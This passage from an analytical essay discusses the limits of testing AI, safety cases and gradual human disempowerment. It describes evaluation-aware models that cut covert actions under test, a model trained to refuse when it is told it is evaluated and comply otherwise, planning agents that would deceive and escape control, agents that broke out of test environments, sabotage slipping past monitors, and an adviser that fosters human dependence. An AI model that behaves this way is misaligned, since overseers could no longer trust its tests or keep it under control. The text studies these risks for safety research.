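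The best evidence that a product is very reliable comes from years of use across many copies. American telephone switches, for instance, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Before a launch, engineers gain confidence by keeping a design simple and changing as little as possible from designs they already trust. AI developers can't easily copy this approach, because each new model is valuable largely for what earlier models couldn't do.

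### Why AI is harder to test

AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can easily copy a model and test the copies in parallel. A million copies could complete three billion hours of testing in about four months. But the 3/n bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that even an operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from results in another. People use general-purpose AI for tasks that no tester thought of, and some users try to make it misbehave.

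Someone also has to decide whether each result was a failure, which is easy when a program crashes but hard when it gives subtly bad legal advice. The trials may not be independent either. A million copies of a system that answer nearly the same question in nearly the same way provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

A worse difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to a task. In tests, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. The drop may therefore overstate how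 much the training would reduce covert actions in real use.

### Systems that are good only in tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry about evaluation awareness into a theorem. He describes a system by its policy π(a | h, z), the probability that it takes action a given the conversation so far, h, and any clue z about whether this is a test. He makes three assumptions:

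1. Testers see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
2. Systems can act on the clue z.
3. Some pair of different systems behave identically in all the conversations that testers might see, but differently in others.

No number of tests of this kind can then distinguish those two systems. The probability of any test record depends on what the testers do and how the system responds, and both are the same for the two systems.

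The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the theorem shows what testers would have to rule out. It also limits how much tests can raise confidence, because evidence that two explanations predict equally well can't change their relative odds. Someone who starts out thinking that a model is ten times more likely to behave well everywhere than only in tests should still think so after it has passed a million tests. Her confidence has to come from something else, such as an understanding of what training usually produces.

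Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the tests, but they appear only half the time in real use. A robust agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while a conditional agent takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
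|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting, so the conditional agent failed about eight times in the tests. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. The rate in use was more than 3,000 times higher. The calculation is correct for the test environment but does not apply to the environment where the agent was used.

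Testers can limit the problem by making tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's surroundings reveal about whether it is being tested. If tests and real uses are equally common and the system can always tell them apart, its surroundings reveal one bit of information. If they reveal only 0.007 of a bit, the chance of any given behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most about 10 percentage points. This gives developers a reason to make tests realistic, but a difference of 10 percentage points would still be far larger than a target failure rate of one in a million.

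To show that training can produce systems that are good only in tests, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print "REFUSE" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "COMPLY" when told that it was in real use. With the exact instructions from training, it printed the correct word for every new question.

This shows that someone can deliberately create such a switch with ordinary training, but not that one is likely to appear unintentionally. The switch was also crude. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It almost never printed "COMPLY", even when the instructions indicated real use. A tester who tried a few different wordings would have noticed something strange. A more capable model could presumably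 respond to the meaning of the instructions, or to subtler clues, and would be harder to catch.

Santos-Grueiro recommends looking inside the model. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, so a record of their internal states could distinguish the systems. He doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting those states are good enough for strong guarantees.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that tests are unlikely to reveal whether a long-term planning agent is dangerous. An agent that plans far ahead to achieve a goal has a reason to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance, because they might otherwise interfere. Until then, it has a reason to behave well. Giving it a real opportunity to escape would be dangerous, and although a fake one would be safe, a sufficiently capable agent might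 recognise it. They conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The argument is strong for an agent that can reliably recognise a fake opportunity, but weaker for one that is sometimes fooled, since a single mistake may be enough to warn the developers. It is hard to know when models have become reliable at this, because a model that recognises every trap looks just like one that has stopped misbehaving. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got past the restrictions on their test or training environments, which implies that testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous and needs its own safety argument.

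### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, gives an argument for it, and supports each step with evidence. Other people then challenge the safety case by looking for false assumptions and missing steps.

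Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments about AI into four categories:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** outside measures, such as monitoring, would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but won't.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable to developers as their systems improve. The trustworthiness argument faces Santos-Grueiro's problem directly. The deference argument faces it too, because someone must first establish that the advisers are trustworthy.

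In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, developers can't rule out that their model is capable of causing a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities or undermine the systems that monitor it. They may have circumstantial evidence that it isn't deceptive, but no simple argument. They therefore can't base a safety case on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe, and it would be hard to base one on its trustworthiness.

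The following is a made-up example of a control argument for a model like this. The company wants to use the model as a programmer.

- *Claim:* the model will not sabotage the company's software.
- *Argument:* all its code goes through a monitor that catches sabotage, and the company will shut the model down at the first attempt.
- *Evidence:* a "red team", whose job is to play the attacker, submits 300 different pieces of sabotaged code. The monitor catches all of them.
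- *Challenge:* reviewers look for attacks that the red team missed, and for ways to get code into the software without going through the monitor.

By the 3/n rule, the monitor misses at most 1% of attacks like these. Since the model would be withdrawn from use after its first failed attempt, it has at most about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. Evaluation awareness matters much less here than in ordinary tests, because the red team supplies the bad behaviour instead of waiting for the model to show it. But the bound assumes that the model's attacks would be no harder to catch than the red team's, which is difficult to believe if the model is a better programmer than anyone on the team.

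A model can do harm while its developers are training it, although most discussion of safety cases is about deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

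OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully trust the model's alignment. It thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it looks for weaknesses in the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out.

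OpenAI organises these protections into four layers, so that the others can still prevent harm if one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Four layers that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would together miss one in 100 million if their failures were independent, but still 1% if they all missed the same actions. An action that is hard for one layer to catch may be hard for the others too, just as some inputs made several teams' programs fail at once.

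It also matters who challenges the argument. OpenAI describes review by its own Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. People inside an organisation understand the system best, but they may also want to conclude that it is safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully followed them. That seems fair, because a developer who has to write down an argument can at least find out which steps have no evidence.

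### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case might conclude that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but the case itself could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

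Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

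Serious flaws are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

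Ord and colleagues' main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. First, several theories imply that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and it would be dangerous only if it lost that charge. Third, if black holes could lose their charge without evaporating, cosmic rays would have been making similar ones for billions of years, and any that could quickly swallow the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

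The physicists published no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. In the formula, a number that small barely affects the total risk, which depends almost entirely on the chance that the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in 10,000, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in 10 million. With the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, this comes to 650 expected deaths.

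Ord and colleagues consider someone who would accept the collider if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They think showing that it is this low would need a separate argument, and that the collider's safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

An earlier accelerator shows that the concern about flaws was reasonable. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States had run for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

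That correction also suggests that Ord and colleagues may be too pessimistic about colliders. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, and a collider could destroy the Earth only if several strange things about physics were all true. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed could easily be far below 0.15%.

There are two natural objections to the formula. One is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report says. That is true if the report puts the risk at 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower. The other is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works only when there is no plausible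 way for the action to cause a disaster.

Many experts think there is one for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. A flaw in an AI safety case is therefore much more worrying than a flaw in a collider's. The AI figures below are only illustrative.

| Case | Risk if sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
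| Collider | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Advanced AI | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 400 |

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calls for a formal treatment of doubts about software safety claims. The most cautious treatment assumes that disaster is certain if the safety argument is flawed. Someone who is 95% sure that an AI safety case is sound could then claim only that the risk of disaster is at most about 5%.

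In the AI example, lowering the headline risk figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the total risk, while halving the risk if the argument is flawed would halve the total. Developers would therefore gain more by reducing the harm if they are wrong, perhaps by releasing a system slowly and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

They can also add a second argument, as the collider physicists did. If it also has a one in 20 chance of a flaw, independent of any flaw in the first, both fail one time in 400 and the total risk drops to about one in 8,000. Independent arguments that an AI is safe are hard to find, though. A model that can detect when people are watching could mislead them in behavioural tests, in its written reasoning and in its answers about its goals, so these three sources of evidence may not be independent.

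## Would safe AI systems add up to a good society?

A proof or a safety case usually covers one AI system in one setting. Even if every AI system in the world had a sound one, behaved as specified, and had a specification that matched what its owner wanted, the combined outcome could still be bad. People who each get what they want can together produce something that hardly any of them want. For example, a hundred fishing crews that each catch as much as they want can empty a sea, and better boats let them empty it sooner.

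### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over society by small steps, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People today influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also serve people because they depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

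In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI that did nearly all mental work better than people would leave workers with few other jobs to move to.

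AI could replace people in work and decision-making without anyone planning it. A company that makes a person review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Once young people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, so employers switch to AI sooner. People may get little warning from wages. In a simplified model inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

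Important work could start to drift away from human values while people still seem to be doing it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. The drift may start at that stage if the teams are more efficient but their work expresses different values from the work of people without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from 100% to 5%. People are then five times as rich as before, but if the price of land has risen twentyfold, they can afford only a quarter as much of it.

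If every AI has an owner, someone must own the other 95%. But that owner may be a company that reinvests everything to keep up with its rivals, and its human shareholders may have little real control over it.

The ideas, customs and stories that make up a culture compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed human hosts. This has limited the damage they can do, since an ideology that destroys its followers has no one left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and read most of the world's material could remove that limit. They could also test new ideas on people much faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

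Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it seems to have lasted partly because language models can easily reproduce it.

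Human culture might flourish and still lose its influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states that govern them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further, arguing that the whole process starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. That is plausible, but the paper's main evidence is that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, and researchers still dispute how large those effects are.

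Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that get their money from oil instead of taxes, which political scientists call *rentier states*, tend to answer less to their citizens. If AI companies produced most of the wealth, other governments would be in a similar position.

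AI could also replace the people who enforce a government's orders. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers know this. An AI soldier that does exactly what its owner wants would never refuse, so in this case alignment would remove a protection that people have now.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not correct each other. States regulate markets and voters choose governments, but influence can also pass from one system to another for bad purposes. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape the law and public opinion. Fixing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. If the state also protected them from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they see and hear.

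Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual human disempowerment could end in human extinction and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping" it. They suggest measures such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect these limits to delay disempowerment at best, because the more wealth is lost to a rule, the more companies gain by getting around it.

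### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that aligned AI would warn people. Voters could ask where society was heading and get an honest answer, which people in earlier crises could not. But honest advice to each person separately can speed up a harmful trend. Suppose a hundred competing companies each ask whether to replace their staff with AI. The accurate answer for each may be yes, because the others will do it anyway. To avoid this outcome, the companies need an agreement they can enforce on each other.

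AI could also help people coordinate, by finding terms that everyone prefers and checking that everyone follows them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. So the objection is good where people can make binding deals, though whether they can is a separate problem. It is weaker for people who have nothing to offer the other side.

The advisers may also be less aligned than they seem. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice, which can change how much the human relies on it. If the adviser is rewarded for approval in each round and gives enough weight to future rewards, its best strategy is to make the human more dependent. In one worked example, it does best by simply answering when a session lasts 15 rounds, but by cultivating reliance when a session lasts 16.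 A tester who checked only the shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. This adviser doesn't meet the assumption that every AI does what its owner wants, but companies may well train advisers like it because approval is easy to measure.

People who own AI systems, or shares in the companies that do, receive the profits, but most people own too little for this to replace their wages. Even large owners can lose their position when an economy changes quickly. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them kept their houses, which is mildly reassuring. But their state's courts protected them, and a state that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to protect them.

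People would also keep their votes, and could use them to demand a share of the new wealth. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state no longer needed them to.

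Perhaps people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios of gradual catastrophe, society puts up no serious opposition. He says that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, whereas new technologies have often provoked resistance that changed their course. People also act on what they expect. Just as a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

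He gives good reasons to doubt that the future will follow a smooth curve. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they explain why it might not last. A country that turns down the economic benefits of AI may fall behind one that accepts them. Conflict doesn't necessarily bring safety either, since workers who strike against automation might stop it or might convince their employers to automate faster.

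### Can good values compete?

These arguments rely heavily on competition. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith tries to separate several problems that people tend to conflate.

One problem is whether humans can compete. He thinks they eventually can't compete as workers. But a father who hires a guard to protect his children doesn't need to be good at fighting. The guard does the work, and the father's values direct it. Similarly, AI could do all the work in a world that human values still steer. Another problem is the extra cost of making an AI pursue the right goals, but the assumption that every AI does what its owner wants removes that cost.

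Some competition leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. This is a serious problem, but nobody wants the waste, so everybody has a reason to look for an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

He worries more about competition in which good values are a handicap. The researcher Paul Christiano has discussed the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Suppose a utilitarian is competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them, the utilitarian is at no disadvantage.

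The assumption fails if winning requires something that good agents won't do. Carlsmith's extreme example is *locusts*, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When locusts reach a new galaxy, they might burn nearly all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Even the paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because it needs matter left for paperclips, so it would agree with the utilitarian that both should slow down. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn the galaxy.

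More ordinary handicaps could have the same effect. Good agents might refuse to lie, or spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies. They might take time to consider whether a profitable plan causes suffering, while a rival skips that step.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is a bit of a cheat, because he gets to pick the rival. For almost any set of values, you can imagine another that would beat it. The question is whether real competition would ever produce that rival.

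### A small handicap over a long time

A simple model shows how much a small handicap could matter. Two groups start with equal resources. Because of its values, one of them grows more slowly than the other by g per year. After t years, the slower group's share of all resources is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(gt))

The table uses a handicap of one percentage point a year (g = 0.01). The last column shows what happens if the slower group starts with 90% of everything.

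| Years | Share if the groups start equal | Share if the slower group starts with 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 50 | 38% | 85% |
| 100 | 27% | 77% |
| 200 | 12% | 55% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6% |

A large head start therefore only delays the decline. But if the faster group grows at 3% a year and the slower one at 2%, the slower group will still be about 22,000 times as rich after 500 years as it was at the start. Whether that is a disaster depends on what counts as a good outcome. If a decent minimum for everyone is enough, the slower group may have lost nothing important. If the aim is a near-best future and value rises in proportion to resources, it has lost more than 99% of what was available.

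These results depend on several assumptions, and any of them could be wrong.

- **Growth continues for centuries.** At 3% a year, an economy grows more than three million times over in 500 years. If both groups ran out of room after 50 years, the slower one would keep 38%.
- **The handicap never shrinks.** Protecting a fixed number of people costs a smaller and smaller fraction of a growing economy. If the gap between the growth rates itself shrank by 1% a year, the slower group's share would level off at about 27% and never reach zero.
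- **Neither group takes anything from the other.** This assumption favours the slower group, since a richer rival could simply seize what it has.
- **The groups never make a deal, and nobody switches sides.** A treaty that limited growth could freeze the shares at any point, and so could successful persuasion.

A group that refuses to exploit workers may fall behind at first, but it isn't obvious why the refusal should lower its growth by a full percentage point every year once machines do all the work. This shrinking handicap deserves more attention than it usually gets. Locusts, which spend everything on growth, might still keep their advantage over agents that spend some of their resources on enjoying life.

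### Defence and early agreement

The model's result would also be very different if people could hold on to what they had. An attacker would need to send a great deal of material across enormous distances, so whoever reached a star first might be able to defend it with relatively few resources. Locusts would then get only the places they reached first, and the race would end when nothing was left to claim. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and therefore that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value.

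Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about wars in space, and his surprise is reasonable because nobody has ever fought one. The most efficient large structures may be easy targets. Some weapons might destroy a region without capturing it, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants resources but would still kill the defender. The argument from distance is also little reassurance on Earth, where any competition between AI systems would begin.

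A more reliable answer might be to prevent locusts from ever existing. Nearly everyone else would lose to them, so nearly everyone has a reason to support a ban. The ban has to be agreed before locusts exist, because they would never agree to it. Carlsmith tentatively thinks the best futures require a good deal of this kind of control.

The idea also scares him, with good reason. An authority that could stop anyone, anywhere, from creating a certain kind of mind would need great foresight and power, and its rulers might use that power to crush all rivals or halt all change. The authority would also have to watch for slow drift. Agents that come to value growth for its own sake may do slightly better than those that don't, so ordinary competition could produce locust-like agents without anyone designing them. A ban that had to last forever would also risk lock-in.

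A world of locusts might have some value. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks the chance of a terrible result is much too high to let competition run freely.

### Competition as the source of human values

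Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argued the other side at a workshop in December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists his talk as "When does competition lead to recognisable values?" He points out that fierce competition has already produced human values once. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness. In his account, even anger is useful, because it makes people punish cheats. Many other animals have similar drives, which suggests they are not a rare accident.

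He also doubts that competition ends with a single perfect competitor. Plankton compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet they haven't been reduced to one species. When one kind becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its numbers. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. If it applied to AI, any locust that did well would attract enemies adapted to beat it.

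Millidge thinks this kind of cooperation requires that no agent be stronger than all the others combined, that both sides can gain from trade, and that agents remember who cheated them. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. People follow rules like "don't steal" partly because they can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. A sufficiently intelligent AI might be able to, and it would then cooperate only when it benefited from doing so. Millidge isn't sure that AI systems will meet these conditions. They might merge, for example, or read each other's minds so well that trust becomes unnecessary.

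Even if the conditions do hold, AI systems would be kind to the other AI systems they need, and they may not need humans. Evolution gave people affection and a sense of fairness, but people still run factory farms, where the chickens can't join a coalition or punish anyone who breaks a promise. Millidge's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that competition destroys everything of value, but a much weaker reply to the claim that competition will push humans aside.

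### Rivalry between states

Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2024 that competition between states strongly affects how well they treat their people. They write, in a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that whatever works for competing states "becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A useful invention can even make people worse off if it helps unequal states defeat more equal ones. Early farming may be an example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than foragers, but farming fed far more people, including soldiers, on the same land.

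Levine and Modica, in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, reach a similarly gloomy conclusion with a formal model. When conflict decides which societies survive and outsiders have little influence, a single state tends to dominate. In their simplest example, that state has inefficiently high taxes, overpaid officials and low welfare. They predict that the groups most likely to overthrow it are fanatics who care only about power, so bad rulers may not give way to better ones.

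Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied to MacInnes at a workshop in July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states.

A made-up game, much simpler than a full evolutionary model, shows how that might be possible. In each round, two governments choose whether to protect their citizens or squeeze them for military power. The points show how well each government does by its own standards, with the row player's listed first.

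| | Rival protects | Rival squeezes |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Squeeze** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, each government does better by squeezing its citizens, whatever the other does. This can change if the rivalry continues after each round with probability δ and, once either government squeezes, both do so from then on. If both keep protecting their citizens, each expects 3/(1 − δ) points. A government that squeezes now, while the other protects, expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Protection is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. With δ at 0.9, protection is worth 30 points and squeezing 14.

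Having just two states helps because each has only one rival to watch and knows whom to punish. That isn't hopelessly unrealistic, given how far the United States and China lead in AI. But the equilibrium depends on each state being able to punish the other later. If one side expects AI to give it a decisive victory, the rivalry may end after a single round, and squeezing is again the better strategy. Mutual squeezing is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, so two states that start out squeezing may never stop.

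MacInnes and Patell can therefore both be right. Competition can push states to treat people badly even if there is a possible stable arrangement in which they don't. To guarantee a good outcome, we would need a reason to expect that arrangement rather than a worse one, and showing that it would be stable doesn't give us that reason.

### The search for a good equilibrium

The July 2025 workshop was the first of a series on what a stable society might look like after AGI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, helped organise it. In their talks, Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings could live together as parents and children do, and Tianyi Qiu presented evidence that AI output can influence what people write and so entrench particular beliefs.

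According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Duvenaud said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The best plan he knew of was still, more or less, to ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold. He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. His judgement doesn't show that a good trajectory is impossible, and few people have worked on the problem for long. But anyone who wanted to guarantee that safe AI systems would add up to a good society would have to start by describing at least one such trajectory.

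One takeaway from the second workshop, held in San Diego that December, was that a worldwide basic income would be enormously expensive. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, or roughly 70% of what the world now produces. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take less than 1% of it. Timing is part of the difficulty, because governments can't afford the scheme before the growth happens, and by the time they can, the people who need it may have little power to demand it.

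The organisers planned a third meeting for May 2026 in Berkeley and gave more prominence to politics. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they ask how political systems can adapt to a world in which humans are "no longer necessary". Duvenaud announced speakers including Samuel Hammond on "Post-AGI Statecraft", Andrew Critch on "Schelling Goodness" and Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Judging by its title, Christiano's talk took up the task that Duvenaud had found undone the year before, though even a convincing picture of a good future would not show how likely that future is.

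### Aligning institutions as well as AI

At the first workshop, Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute presented a more constructive proposal, *full-stack alignment*. The "stack" runs from the AI model up through the companies, markets and governments that build and use it. Lowe argues that researchers have to align all these levels together, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will pursue the company's goals even when they are flawed. If investors reward the company for increasing the time people spend on their screens, for example, a better AI will increase it further.

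Lowe's group also thinks the usual ways of telling an AI what people value are too crude. A ranking of preferences might record that a man chooses to gamble every night, but not that he wishes he didn't. Written instructions such as "support the user's wellbeing" leave almost everything to interpretation. The group wants *thick models of value*, which would contain more of the structure behind people's choices, so that an AI or an institution could distinguish lasting values from passing impulses.

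Full-stack alignment targets the right problem, because gradual disempowerment happens through institutions, and a better chatbot doesn't change what a stock market rewards. But institutions are under competitive pressure too. A company that adopts a richer picture of its customers' values may lose those customers to one that exploits their impulses, and a country that regulates both companies may lose investment to another country. Full-stack alignment would need rules that competitors can't easily escape, and a good model of value doesn't provide them. Someone would also have to decide whose values go into the model.

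Nobody can yet measure whether a whole society is aligned in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues propose some indicators, including the AI share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could start collecting such figures now, and a sharp change in several of them would be a useful warning. But Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are beyond which people could no longer recover their influence, so for now a government could track every indicator and still not know how much time it had left.

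## Can a transformed society be predicted or tried out first?

Anyone who guarantees that a society will be good has to predict something about it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting the course of history is logically impossible, so more data wouldn't help. If his argument covered every kind of social prediction, nobody could guarantee anything about a society in advance.

### Popper's argument

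Popper (1957), in *The Poverty of Historicism*, attacked the view that social scientists can discover the path of history and foretell where it leads. His refutation begins with three statements:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

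He concludes that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

The claim that knowledge shapes history is hard to deny. Popper thinks even people who see ideas as mere by-products of material conditions must admit it, and transformative AI would be an extreme case. The claim that nobody can predict new knowledge needs more defence, though *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper calling it "convincing in itself". Anyone who could state in full today what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery.

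People can sometimes predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. For decades, chip engineers correctly expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling, without yet knowing how they would achieve it.

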